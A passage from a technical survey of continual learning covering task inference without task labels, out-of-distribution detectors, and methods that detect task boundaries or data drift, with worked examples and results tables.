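| Features learned by comparing | 20 stored images per class | All earlier images |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| Only classes within a task | 34.8% | 56.6% |

Comparing classes across tasks raised accuracy by about six points with the small buffer and ten with all the data. But keeping all the earlier images raised it by 22 points even when the features were learned without comparing classes across tasks. So most of the shortfall with replay is not due to missing cross-task comparisons. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suspect that, with so few old examples, learning one task does too little to improve the network's features for the others.

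Forgetting was not the main cause either. When the test classes and the possible answers were kept fixed as training continued, the version that compared all classes lost only 0.4 points with 20 images per class and 4.0 points with two. The usual measure of forgetting gives much higher figures, 28.8 and 81.6 points, because it also includes the accuracy lost as the number of possible answers grows.

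### The gap in recent work

The gap between the two settings remains large for networks that learn their own features. *PatchAdaNet* (2026), a method that learns without class labels, reaches a final accuracy of 85–90% on CIFAR-10 with task identity and 55–60% without it. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, its accuracy stays between about 45% and 65% with task identity, but without it, accuracy falls from roughly 50% after the first task to 15–20% after the last. Part of that fall occurs because the number of possible answers grows from five to 100, but we can't tell how much without comparable results from joint training.

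A strong pretrained network can eliminate the part of the accuracy loss that comes from the continual learning method. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that KLDA, which uses a frozen pretrained model only to extract features, can match the accuracy of fine-tuning that model on all the classes together.

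## Inferring the task from the input

Using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting, but without task identity a learner has no reliable way to choose among the networks' outputs. Task inference, which means identifying the task an input belongs to, would provide one. In *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) worked out how class-incremental learning depends on task inference.

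### Two probabilities

If every class belongs to exactly one task, the probability of a class is a product:

P(class | x) = P(class | x, task) × P(task | x)

Here x is the input and "task" is the task that contains the class. The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task inference. In the task-incremental setting, a model only has to do within-task prediction.

If the model for 6s and 7s gives the earlier Split MNIST image of a 7 a probability of 0.95 of being a "7", and task inference gives that task a probability of 0.6, then the probability of "7" among all ten digits is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

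Kim and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. In this example, the loss is 0.051 for the class within the task, 0.511 for the task, and 0.562 for the class among all ten. The last figure is the sum of the other two, so task inference accounts for about nine-tenths of the total loss. A perfect within-task model would only raise the probability of the right class among all ten from 0.57 to 0.6.

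Their first theorem follows directly. If the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-inference loss is at most δ, the class-incremental loss is at most ε + δ. Conversely, by another theorem, a model whose class-incremental loss is at most η already contains a within-task predictor and a task predictor whose losses are each at most η. The probability of a task is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to its classes. Good within-task prediction and good task inference are therefore necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental performance.

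### Detectors in place of a task label

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from the data a model was trained on. Each task can have its own detector, which gives a probability that the input belongs to that task. The detectors work independently, so their probabilities need not add up to one.

Kim and colleagues prove that task inference and detection limit each other:

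- **From task inference to detection:** If the task-inference loss is at most δ, each task's probability can serve as its detector's output, and every detector then has a loss of at most δ.
- **From detection to task inference:** Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives task probabilities. If detector k has a loss of at most δₖ, and r is the right task, the task-inference loss is at most exp(δᵣ) × Σ(1 − exp(−δₖ)), summed over all tasks.

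The second guarantee gets weaker as tasks accumulate. If every detector has a loss of at most 0.1, the limit is about 0.105 times the number of tasks. The table compares this limit with the worst loss that such detectors could produce, and with the loss from giving every task the same probability.

| Number of tasks | Limit from the theorem | Worst possible loss | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
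| 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 2.43 | 4.61 |

With ten tasks, the theorem guarantees only that good detectors keep the task-inference loss below about 1.05. With 100 tasks, the bound is useless because it is higher than the loss from guessing.

The answer can still be right when the loss is high. In the worst case for ten tasks, the right detector gives 0.905 and each of the other nine gives 0.095. After the division, the right task has a probability of only 0.51, but it still ranks first by a wide margin. This holds for any number of tasks if every detector's loss on that input is below 0.69, because the right detector's output is then above one half and all the others are below it.

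The practical danger is a detector that does well on average but is badly wrong on a few inputs. Suppose each detector confidently claims 2% of the images that belong to other tasks, and these errors are independent. At least one wrong detector will then claim a given image 17% of the time with ten tasks, and 86% of the time with 100 tasks.

### What the theorems assume

The product formula requires that tasks do not overlap, so Kim and colleagues assign a repeated class to the task where it first appeared. If one dataset contains dogs, cats and tigers and the next contains dogs, computers and cars, they treat the later dog pictures as extra training data for the first task.

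This does not work for domain-incremental learning, because several tasks can contribute to the probability of the same answer. Suppose the question is whether a digit is even. The right task has a probability of 0.6, and its model assigns "even" a probability of 0.95. Another task has a probability of 0.4, and its model assigns "even" 0.8. The total for "even" is 0.57 + 0.32 = 0.89, so a mistake about the task matters much less.

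The analysis also concerns a finished model, so it applies however the model was trained, even on a gradual stream. But it leaves out the training itself, which is the hard part of continual learning. The first task's detector has to reject images from tasks that do not exist yet, and later training must not damage it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory shows what a good learner must achieve but not how to achieve it.

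*Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is learnable, which roughly means that some algorithm can approach the lowest possible error given enough data. The proof assumes that out-of-distribution detection is learnable and that some mechanism completely prevents forgetting in each task's model. It applies only to offline learning, where all of a task's data are available together, and its error bound grows with the number of tasks.

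Both assumptions are strong. On the first, Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that detection can be learned under some conditions but not others. Methods with separate masks come close to satisfying the second.

### Is the decomposition more than an identity?

One can object that the theory has very little content. The product formula is just the definition of conditional probability, applied to classes that each belong to one task. *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) derives the same equation from Bayes' theorem in one step. The losses add because the logarithm of a product is a sum. A model that can identify the class can obviously identify the task that contains it. With one class per task, task inference is the entire problem, so the decomposition doesn't simplify it.

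Kim and colleagues call the intuition "quite simple". They see the result's generality as a strength, because it covers every class-incremental model, whether or not its designers thought about task inference. They claim the theory offers practical guidance, which is to train each task's model as a detector instead of an ordinary classifier and to borrow from the large literature on detection. They think earlier attempts to infer the task did poorly because their designers did not know this.

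The objection is right about the formula. It is weaker against the theorem about detectors, which lets someone build the detectors separately and combine them afterwards. But only experiments can show whether a detector trained on one task will reject images from the others.

### Reconstruction error and entropy

Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars introduced expert gates in 2017. For each task, the learner trains an expert network and an autoencoder, which should reconstruct the kind of image it was trained on better than other kinds. At test time, the learner passes the image through all the autoencoders and uses the expert whose autoencoder has the smallest reconstruction error.

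Reconstruction error is a weak guide to the task because it also depends on how simple the image is. An autoencoder trained on other digits may reconstruct a 1 quite well, since a 1 is little more than a line. Kim and colleagues report that expert gates reached only 43.2% on Split MNIST. Hard attention to the task, which has no special mechanism for inferring the task, reached 81.9% when they took the highest output across all its heads.

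Wortsman and colleagues choose among their supermasks by entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. The right mask should give the more certain prediction. Trying every mask separately would be slow with thousands of tasks, so the method does the following:

1. It applies a weighted average of all the masks, with equal weights at first.
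2. It computes the entropy of the output and the gradient of the entropy with respect to each mask's weight.
3. It picks the mask whose weight would reduce the entropy fastest if it increased.

Wortsman and colleagues found that one such step was often enough to pick the right mask among 2,500 tasks made by permuting the pixels of MNIST. Choosing the mask is harder with photographs. On Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes, Kim and colleagues got 50.2% accuracy by choosing the mask this way for one image at a time, and 62.6% by taking the highest output over all the masks. They note that the original method assumes a batch of test images from a single task, as iTAML does. On Split CIFAR-100, iTAML scored only 33.5% with single images.

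Inferring the task from entropy also did worse than using the highest output for HyperNet, a method that generates separate weights for each task, scoring 49.3% against 53.4% on Split CIFAR-10. This makes sense if classifiers are often overconfident about unfamiliar classes, as with the earlier 7 labelled "1", because low entropy is then poor evidence that the mask is right.

### Hard attention with a better detector

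To test their theory, Kim and colleagues kept the gates of hard attention to the task, which protect each task's units from later training, but trained the network on each task with CSI, a method for detecting unfamiliar images. CSI trains the network to treat altered versions of the same image as similar and different images as dissimilar. It counts rotated copies as unfamiliar images, so the network learns to detect images unlike the task's data without seeing any other task. At test time, the network runs with each task's gates in turn and picks the class with the highest output across all tasks.

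The table shows final accuracy without task identity, averaged over five runs. DER++, a strong replay method, stored 200 images for the first two benchmarks and 2,000 for the others. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Benchmark | Hard attention | Hard attention with CSI | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 81.9% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 62.7% | 87.8% | 66.0% |
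| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 41.1% | 63.3% | 53.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 25.6% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 29.8% | 47.1% | 30.5% |

These are large gains for a method that stores no images, but CSI also makes the network better at classifying within each task. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, accuracy with task identity rose from 84.0% to 92.0%. An image classified correctly among all classes is also classified correctly within its task, so dividing accuracy without task identity by accuracy with it gives the share of images correct within their task that stay correct when the other tasks' classes are possible answers. That share was 41.1/84.0 = 49% without CSI and 69% with it. If only within-task accuracy had improved, accuracy without task identity would have been about 45%. Some 18 of the 22 points therefore came from separating the tasks better, as the theory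 predicts.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues changed only the detection. They applied ODIN, which rescales a trained network's outputs and slightly alters its input, to nine methods on Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. They scored each task's detector by how often it rated a random image from its own task above a random image from another task. In eight of the nine methods, accuracy moved in the same direction as this score, although some changes were tiny.

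The exception was learning without forgetting, whose detection score fell from 88.3% to 87.1% while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. Its outputs are strongly biased towards later tasks, and rescaling corrects some of that bias. The detection score doesn't reflect the bias because it measures each detector separately. If one task's outputs run from 0 to 5 and another's from 10 to 15, both detectors can rank images perfectly, but the second task's output will always be higher, so every image will be assigned to that task.

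Networks trained separately are prone to such differences in scale. Kim and colleagues therefore tried multiplying each task's outputs by one constant and adding another, using stored images to choose the constants. This raised the accuracy of hard attention with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2% on Split CIFAR-100 and from 45.7% to 51.7% on Tiny ImageNet with five tasks, but the method lost the advantage of not needing stored images.

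### Comparing a task with the other tasks

A detector trained on one task alone has to distinguish that task from everything else. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-World Continual Learning*, a longer version of the theory, that in class-incremental learning each detector only needs to distinguish its task from the other tasks learned so far. They call this closed-world detection.

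Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, take advantage of this. For each task t, their method estimates

p(x | task t) / p(x | the other tasks)

where both terms are probability densities, and the second comes from stored examples. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other test separates task t from the rest better than a threshold on this ratio.

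Their example uses two bell curves centred on zero, one for task t with a standard deviation of 1 and one for the other tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. Task t is more likely to produce an input near 0 than one near 1. But the other tasks are ten times more likely than task t to produce an input near 0, and they hardly ever produce one near 1. A detector that models only task t would therefore wrongly rate an input of 0 as more likely to belong to task t than an input of 1.

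That mistake arises when one detector compares two inputs. Task inference compares several tasks for one input, and the lemma matters less there. If the densities were exact and all tasks equally common, the task with the highest ratio would also have the highest density, so the division would not change the choice.

The ratio is useful because real scores are not exact densities on a common scale. Each task has its own gates and therefore its own features. If one task's features are twice as spread out along one direction, its densities are all half as large and can't be meaningfully compared with another task's, but the factor of two cancels in the ratio.

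The method works in four steps:

1. During training on a task, hard-attention gates protect earlier tasks, and the classifier gets one extra class, "other", made up of stored examples from earlier tasks.
2. At test time, the method estimates both densities from distances between the input's features and those of known examples.
3. It combines the ratio with a score based on the classifier's outputs, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one across tasks.
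4. It multiplies each task's probability by the within-task probabilities and picks the best class.

Lin and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms strong class-incremental methods, with or without a pretrained network, and that there is almost no forgetting when a pretrained network is used. Their comparison supports the idea that information about the other tasks helps, but the method depends on stored examples for that information.

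### Task identity is still needed in training

All of these methods work without task identity at test time, but most of them use it heavily in training:

| Method | How it infers the task | What it uses task identity for in training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert gates | Smallest reconstruction error | Training an autoencoder and an expert for each task |
| Supermasks | Fastest reduction in entropy | Training and saving a mask for each task |
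| Hard attention with CSI | Highest output over all heads | Training each task's gates and detector |
| Likelihood ratio | Highest density relative to other tasks, plus a classifier score | Training each task's gates; sorting stored examples |
| Generative classifier | Highest image probability over all classes | Nothing beyond the class labels |

If the class labels do not reveal the task, the learner would have to decide when to start a new mask or detector before it could use any of these rules.

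### Recent methods and unfamiliar inputs

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 attaches small trained modules to a pretrained model and infers which module to use. *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes several versions. SEMA learns weights for combining the modules, MOS searches for the right one without extra training, and GR-LoRA runs several candidates and compares their entropies. *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* warns that inference from pretrained features alone becomes less reliable as the new tasks differ more from the pretraining data.

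Task inference can be almost perfect when tasks look different enough. *TAAM* (2026) classifies nodes in graphs, such as papers in a citation network, and identifies the task with near-perfect accuracy on a range of datasets. A node's neighbours presumably help by providing more evidence about its task. Without the module that adapts the network to each task, TAAM's scores fell to as low as 2.0%.

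A deployed learner will also receive inputs that belong to none of its tasks. *Open-World Continual Learning* handles them by adding a task called "none of these". Its score is the product of the detectors' probabilities that the input does not belong to their tasks. For example, if three detectors give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 that the input belongs, the score for "none of these" is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Dividing this by the sum of all four scores, 0.648 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1, gives "none of these" a probability of 62%.

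The inputs that count as unfamiliar change as the learner trains on new tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tests this by showing the learner each new task's test images twice. The learner should reject them as unfamiliar just before training on the task and classify them afterwards. *TOOD* (2026) finds that class-incremental training itself weakens detection. Each new task adds outputs and moves the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the scale of the outputs drifts.

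Models that connect images and text have a similar problem. According to *Incremental Learning of Vision-Language Models via Task Subspace Projection and Dynamic LoRA* (2026), one existing method trains a linear classifier for each task to recognise its images, and another stores only the mean and variance of each task's data and picks the task most similar to the input. Both confuse learned tasks with unlearned ones.

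### Inferring the task from recent history

A single image may not contain enough information to identify its task. An agent in reinforcement learning has more evidence, because it stays in the same task for many steps and sees the results of its actions. Suppose a robot has to either open or close a door, with both tasks equally likely, and pulling the handle earns a reward 80% of the time in the first task and 20% in the second. The probability that the task is to open the door is 80% after one rewarded pull, 94% after two, and 98% after three. Groups of test images from one task help iTAML for the same reason, but the robot collects the evidence itself.

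Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) built the agent 3RL on this principle in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*. A recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from step to step, reads the last 15 states, actions and rewards in the robot experiments. It passes 30 numbers to the parts of the agent that choose actions and estimate their value. The agent also replays experience from earlier tasks. It never receives a task label, and its training does not require the 30 numbers to identify the task explicitly.

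They compared it with replay agents that received the task label, either as an extra input or as a choice of output head. Another agent had several heads but no label, and chose the head with the most confident action and the head with the highest estimated value. The tests used two sequences of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pushing and grasping. One had ten tasks with a million steps each, and the other had 20 tasks with 500,000 steps each.

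3RL had a higher average success rate than every other continual learner on both sequences, including those with task labels. On the longer sequence, it matched a version of itself trained on all the tasks at once. Caccia and colleagues suggest that agents with labels tend to memorise a separate solution for each task, while agents without them have to learn behaviour that adapts quickly.

They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The recurrent network lowered performance on single tasks by 8.2% on average. Larger networks did not help, and on the ten-task sequence, neither did combining the recurrent network with task-specific heads. Across methods, success was lower where the gradients within a training batch varied more, with a correlation of −0.75. This is consistent with 3RL reducing interference between tasks, but the correlation does not establish causation.

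The result is weaker evidence against task labels than it first appears. On the ten-task sequence, the continual learners learned only four tasks. Caccia and colleagues mostly used standard settings for the robot tests because tuning them required too much computation. In a separate set of more than 80,000 runs on an artificial problem, 3RL was more robust to the choice of settings when the problem had many dimensions, but no method had a clear advantage among the best 10% of runs.

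3RL's separate replay buffers depend on a signal that the task has changed, but Caccia and colleagues say that sampling recent experience more often would have the same effect without one. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* attributes the limited progress of task-agnostic agents in general to the difficulty of recognising when the task changes.

An agent can also work without inferring the task. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* (Hafez and Erekmen, 2024) trains an agent to explore Atari games by rewarding it only for finding new situations, then transfers what it learned to a single network that helps with later games. The agent gains general skills to build on, but these don't show which game's rules apply when two games look alike. 3RL can use the rewards to work that out, although Caccia and colleagues concede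 that their robot tasks were fairly easy to tell apart.

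## Detecting that the data have changed

A learner that isn't told when the task changes can try to detect the change itself. The most obvious sign is its own loss, which usually jumps when unfamiliar data arrive and falls again as the network learns them. Detecting the change is enough for a method that only has to consolidate what it has learned, but a method with separate parts for each task must also determine whether the new data belong to a task it has already encountered.

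### Consolidating when the loss levels off

Memory aware synapses normally computes its importances when a task ends. Aljundi and Kelchtermans let the method consolidate whenever the loss reaches a plateau, since the network has then probably learned what it can from the current data. The rule has four steps:

1. Keep a window of the most recent losses.
2. When the window's mean and standard deviation both fall below set thresholds, compute the importances and save the current weights as the anchor.
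3. Record the mean and standard deviation of this plateau, and empty the window.
4. Do not consolidate again until the window's mean exceeds the recorded mean plus one recorded standard deviation. After such a peak, look for the next plateau.

This invented run uses a window of three losses, with thresholds of 0.5 for the mean and 0.1 for the standard deviation. The losses are 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 1.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data change at step 10.

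| Step | Window mean | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.57 | Still learning |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.12 | Mean low enough, but losses still falling |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.05 | Plateau: consolidate; a peak now means a mean above 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.05 | Plateau, but no peak since the last one: do nothing |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.54 | Peak: start looking for a plateau again |
| 13 | 0.57 | 0.25 | Still learning |
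| 14 | 0.37 | 0.09 | Plateau: consolidate |

The last few examples before a plateau may not represent everything the network has learned. The method therefore computes importances on a small buffer of hard examples, those with the highest loss so far, and also trains on this buffer at every step. It averages the importances from all plateaus, because adding them up would make the penalty grow without limit. After five plateaus, each one has a weight of 20%. Aljundi and Kelchtermans also tried averaging each new estimate equally with the running value, which would reduce the first plateau's weight to about 6% after five, but accuracy fluctuated more.

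In one test of the method, a network learned to tell actors apart from six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, shown in order. An annotator indicated only whether two successive sequences of faces showed the same person. Without the penalty on changing important weights, accuracy rose at first and declined after the third episode. With the penalty, it kept rising and ended equal to that of a network trained on the same faces once in shuffled order. On *Breaking Bad*, where the lighting and settings vary more, accuracy was up to twice as high with the penalty as without it.

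In another test, a simulated drone learned to steer through four corridors in turn, and the penalty reduced forgetting of the earlier ones. Aljundi and Kelchtermans acknowledge that the penalty can also slow learning, especially when the new data are more informative than the old. They did not compare their rule with consolidation at known boundaries, so the loss in performance from having to find the plateaus is unknown.

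### Adding an expert when the existing ones fit badly

*TAME* (Zhu, Majzoubi and colleagues, 2022) keeps one of several expert networks active at a time and uses the loss to decide which to train. It smooths the active expert's loss by adding 20% of the newest value to 80% of the previous smoothed value. If the result is more than three standard deviations above the mean of that expert's last 100 losses, the method checks the other experts. It switches to one whose smoothed loss is within its own limit, or creates a new expert if there is none.

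TAME can't compare losses at test time because there are no labels, so a separate selector network, trained on a random sample of stored examples, picks the expert. TAME reached 98.63% on Split MNIST and 62.39% on Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks. It outperformed every method that Zhu and colleagues compared it with, including some that were given task identity at test time.

These results rely on a lot of stored data. TAME removes 98% of each expert's weights to save space and retrains the rest on stored examples. On 20 Permuted MNIST tasks, it reached 87.32% with 6,000 examples per task, but only 62.55% with 100. The CIFAR-100 figure is also hard to interpret. The selector picked the right expert about 62% of the time, so the experts would have to be right almost every time to reach that figure. The test may have counted an answer as correct if it matched the class's position within its task,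 in which case a wrong expert would still answer correctly about one time in five.

Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, make the decision for each example separately. Each expert has a classifier and a generative model of its images. For an example with image x and label y, expert k gets a score of

Nₖ × p(y | x, k) × p(x | k)

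where Nₖ is the number of examples it has already taken on. A possible new expert gets the same product from an untrained network, with a constant α in place of Nₖ. Dividing the scores by their sum gives each expert's responsibility for the example.

Suppose two experts have been assigned 600 and 400 examples, α is 10, and the untrained network gives every example a likelihood of 0.04, so the new expert always scores 0.4. If the existing experts give a familiar example likelihoods of 0.002 and 0.001, they score 1.2 and 0.4, and the method trains both of them on the example, with weights of 75% and 25%. If both give an unfamiliar example a likelihood of 0.0001, they score 0.06 and 0.04, and the new expert has the highest score, with a responsibility of 80%.

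A single example cannot train a network, so the method puts unfamiliar examples into a short-term memory. Once the memory holds 500 or 1,000 examples, depending on the dataset, the method trains a new expert on them and empties the memory. This assumes that all the examples in the memory belong together, which is reasonable if unfamiliar data arrive in long runs.

On Split MNIST, the method reached 93.70% accuracy when it had to detect task boundaries itself, compared with 93.81% when it was given task labels in training. The class labels probably helped it detect the boundaries, since an expert trained only on 0s and 1s should give the label "2" a low probability. Choosing an expert at test time was harder. On Split CIFAR-10, the classifiers averaged 88.20% on their own tasks at the end of training, the same as when they first learned them, but the generative models identified the right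 task for only 48.18% of images.

### Doing without a firm decision

A learner can also track several possible boundaries at once. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) does this with a meta-learned model, one trained on many tasks so that it can learn another from a few examples. The method, MOCA, maintains a probability for every possible run length, the number of examples since the last change. For each run length, it also keeps a version of the model adapted to only that many recent examples.

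When a new label arrives, MOCA multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that the corresponding version of the model gave to the label, then rescales the results to add up to one. Before the next example, it allows for a change by giving a run length of zero a fixed probability λ, and increases all the other run lengths by one.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and a learner assigns 90% probability to a run length of 20 and 10% to a change just now. The version adapted to 20 examples gives the next label a probability of 0.02, and the unadapted version gives it 0.2. Multiplying these by 90% and 10% gives 0.018 and 0.02, so the probability of a change rises to 53%. If the following label has a probability of 0.02 under the old version, 0.4 under the version adapted to one example and 0.2 under the unadapted one, the probability of the old run length drops to 4%. Because predictions average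 over all the versions, the learner shifts towards the new task without ever having to decide where the boundary is.

Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with the same model given the true task boundaries. MOCA performed nearly as well as that model at predicting points on a wave whose height and phase changed without notice, however often the changes occurred. On coloured digits, it did so only when changes were rare. In a decision problem where only a few situations revealed that the rewards had changed, and changes were frequent, MOCA did no better than a method that used a fixed number of recent examples.

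In *Clustering-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, Lamers, Vidal and colleagues (2023) avoid having to decide whether the data have changed. Averaged gradient episodic memory needs a boundary signal to identify which stored examples are old. Their version instead updates the memory after every batch. It assigns each new example to the nearest of a fixed number of clusters and, if that cluster is full, discards the cluster's oldest example. Examples of an old task therefore stay in memory if later examples are closer to other clusters. When Lamers and colleagues assigned examples to clusters at random, examples of old tasks disappeared from memory almost immediately after each task switch.

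The table shows accuracy averaged over the tasks seen so far and over training, for a small network with shared outputs.

| Stream | No protection | Clustered memory | Memory with known boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes per task | 80.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| Clothing images, two classes per task | 80.7% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Clothing images, rotated | 46.8% | 60.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated | 34.6% | 34.3% | 35.6% |

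The remaining gap may be partly because the clustered memory also contains examples of the current task. In the two-weight example, after the first step on B, A's gradient is (−2, −0.02) and B's is (1.6, 1.6). The method corrects the next step if the memory holds only A's examples. If half of them come from B, the average gradient is (−0.2, 0.79). Its inner product with B's gradient is positive, so the method takes the harmful step unchanged. In this example, the method stops correcting the step once B makes up more than about 39% of the memory.

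### Comparing new data through a frozen model

The loss is awkward to use for detecting changes in the data, because it also changes whenever the learner does. Two methods from 2026 instead compare batches using a large pretrained model that stays fixed.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, do this for language models with a method called FiUni. It passes a few examples from each batch through the original model and finds the main directions of a layer's inputs and of the loss gradients at its outputs. Together these approximate the main directions of the Fisher information matrix. The similarity of two batches is

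s = ½ [‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖²/r + ‖VᵢᵀVⱼ‖²/r]

where the columns of U are the r main gradient directions, the columns of V are the r main input directions, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The result is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are all perpendicular. If two batches share two of their four directions on each side and the rest are perpendicular, it is 0.5.

FiUni compares each batch with the directions stored from earlier phases of the stream and takes the highest similarity:

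- **Above the upper threshold,** it continues training the adapter for that phase. An adapter is a small trainable addition to the frozen model.
- **Between the thresholds,** it enlarges that adapter with new directions.
- **Below the lower threshold,** it creates a new adapter from the batch's own directions.

Each adapter adds URVᵀ to a frozen weight matrix, where U and V stay fixed and only the small matrix R changes. The model uses the sum of all adapters, so it needs no task identity at test time.

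Han and colleagues tested whether similarity tracks the kind of task by comparing 32 examples from each of 15 language datasets. Related datasets mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9, and unrelated ones below 0.6. They then joined the datasets into a stream without marking the boundaries. FiUni created new adapters when the stream moved from textual inference to word meanings, and from word meanings to cause and effect. But it merged some datasets that people treat as separate tasks, which may or may not be a mistake depending on how one defines a task. It enlarged the adapter for the inference dataset MNLI when CB, another inference dataset, arrived, and it reused the adapter for Yelp reviews on Amazon reviews.

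FiUni also reacted to changes that barely affected the loss, such as the switch from Amazon reviews to Yahoo questions. A loss-based detector could easily miss such changes.

The table compares final scores, averaged over tasks and task orders. TRACE is a collection of eight tasks, including code completion and arithmetic. "Best with boundaries" is the highest score in each column among the methods that were given the boundaries and did not use replay.

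| Model and method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, sequential fine-tuning | 39.3 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
| T5-large, best with boundaries | 72.7 | 70.0 | 23.1 |
| T5-large, FiUni | 75.0 | 68.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sequential fine-tuning | 74.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best with boundaries | 77.6 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FiUni | 77.9 | 76.0 | 55.2 |

FiUni beat the methods that were given task boundaries in five of the six comparisons. On the 15 tasks with T5-large, it trained 3.6 million weights, compared with 35 and 44 million for two of the other methods. But its adapters also differ from theirs, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from detecting changes in the data. FiUni also helped the larger model less on the four tasks, where sequential fine-tuning came within about three points of FiUni's score.

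For images, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LargeMonitor*, use a frozen vision model from the DINOv3 family. Their method compares the features of each batch with those of the most recent images, usually 512 of them, and calculates a similarity C. It then adds up evidence of a lasting drop:

S ← max(0, S + (μ − C) − 0.5σ)

Here μ is the recent median similarity and σ is the typical deviation from that median. The method raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen multiple of σ and then starts again with a new baseline.

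Suppose μ is 0.80, σ is 0.02 and the multiple is 4, so S must exceed 0.08 to trigger an alarm. One odd batch with a similarity of 0.75 raises S to 0.04, and S returns to zero over the next four normal batches. A lasting drop to 0.77 adds 0.02 per batch and triggers the alarm on the fifth batch.

After an alarm, a model that handles both images and text processes examples from before and after the suspected change. It identifies whether the stream contains new classes, a new visual style, corrupted images or nothing unusual. The learner can then respond differently to each, for example by keeping many of the corrupted images out of its buffer.

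Yuan and colleagues first used the alarms alone to temporarily change how many training steps an existing method, MVP, took on each batch. On streams where tasks overlapped, accuracy averaged over the stream rose in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. Final accuracy rose in seven but fell by 1.0 and 1.6 points in the other two. A control with the same extra training at random times would show how much the timing mattered.

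When the method also used the type of change, average accuracy rose from 80.51% to 82.14% on a stream that mixed new classes, new styles and corruption, but final accuracy rose only from 82.06% to 82.24%. Yuan and colleagues call this version an "oracle" in one place, which usually means it was given the right answers, so the gain may not reflect the model's own diagnoses.

### Gradual drift

Detectors that look for a jump in the loss can miss a slow change, however large. In the invented run above, the method consolidates at step 6 and cannot do so again until the mean loss rises above 0.38. If the data change so slowly that the network adapts and its loss never exceeds 0.37, the method never consolidates again, so the penalty protects the first task but nothing the network learns afterwards.

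TAME has a similar weakness because its limit follows the loss. Suppose the loss rises by a small amount d with every batch. Once the rise fills the window of 100 losses, their mean is about 50d below the current loss, and three standard deviations come to about 87d. The limit, which is the mean plus three standard deviations, therefore stays about 36d above the current loss, and the method never raises an alarm. Zhu and colleagues tested only abrupt changes.

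When Lee and colleagues mixed neighbouring tasks of Split MNIST during each transition, accuracy was 93.22%, compared with 93.23% for abrupt switches. Their method evaluates each example separately, so it can handle batches that contain both tasks. It might do worse if the examples themselves changed slowly, because the current expert would adapt to each slight change.

CORe50 was a harder test for LargeMonitor. The dataset consists of videos of household objects in which the surroundings change but the objects stay the same. Only the largest vision model, with 6.7 billion weights, detected every change without error. The three smaller models detected changes late or missed some.

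### False alarms

Noise causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose a TAME expert's losses average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its limit is 0.45. A single batch with a loss of 0.80 raises the smoothed loss only to 0.40, but a second such batch in a row raises it to 0.48 and sets off an alarm. Without smoothing, the first batch would have set it off. Zhu and colleagues found that smoothing prevented TAME from adding unnecessary experts.

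A false alarm does more harm in some methods than in others. If memory aware synapses consolidates twice on the same data, those data only count double in the average. In methods that add experts, a false alarm can create an unnecessary one, which stays unless the method prunes it and gives the learner another wrong option at test time. When Lee and colleagues set α too high on Split MNIST, their method created seven experts for five tasks and reached only 87.07% accuracy. Removing the two redundant experts lowered accuracy slightly further, to 86.01%.

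FiUni reduces the effect of noise by requiring two batches in a row to point to the same decision. It also enforces a minimum interval between new adapters, and another between enlargements. These rules delay its response to changes in the data, and a task shorter than the interval between new adapters might never get its own adapter.

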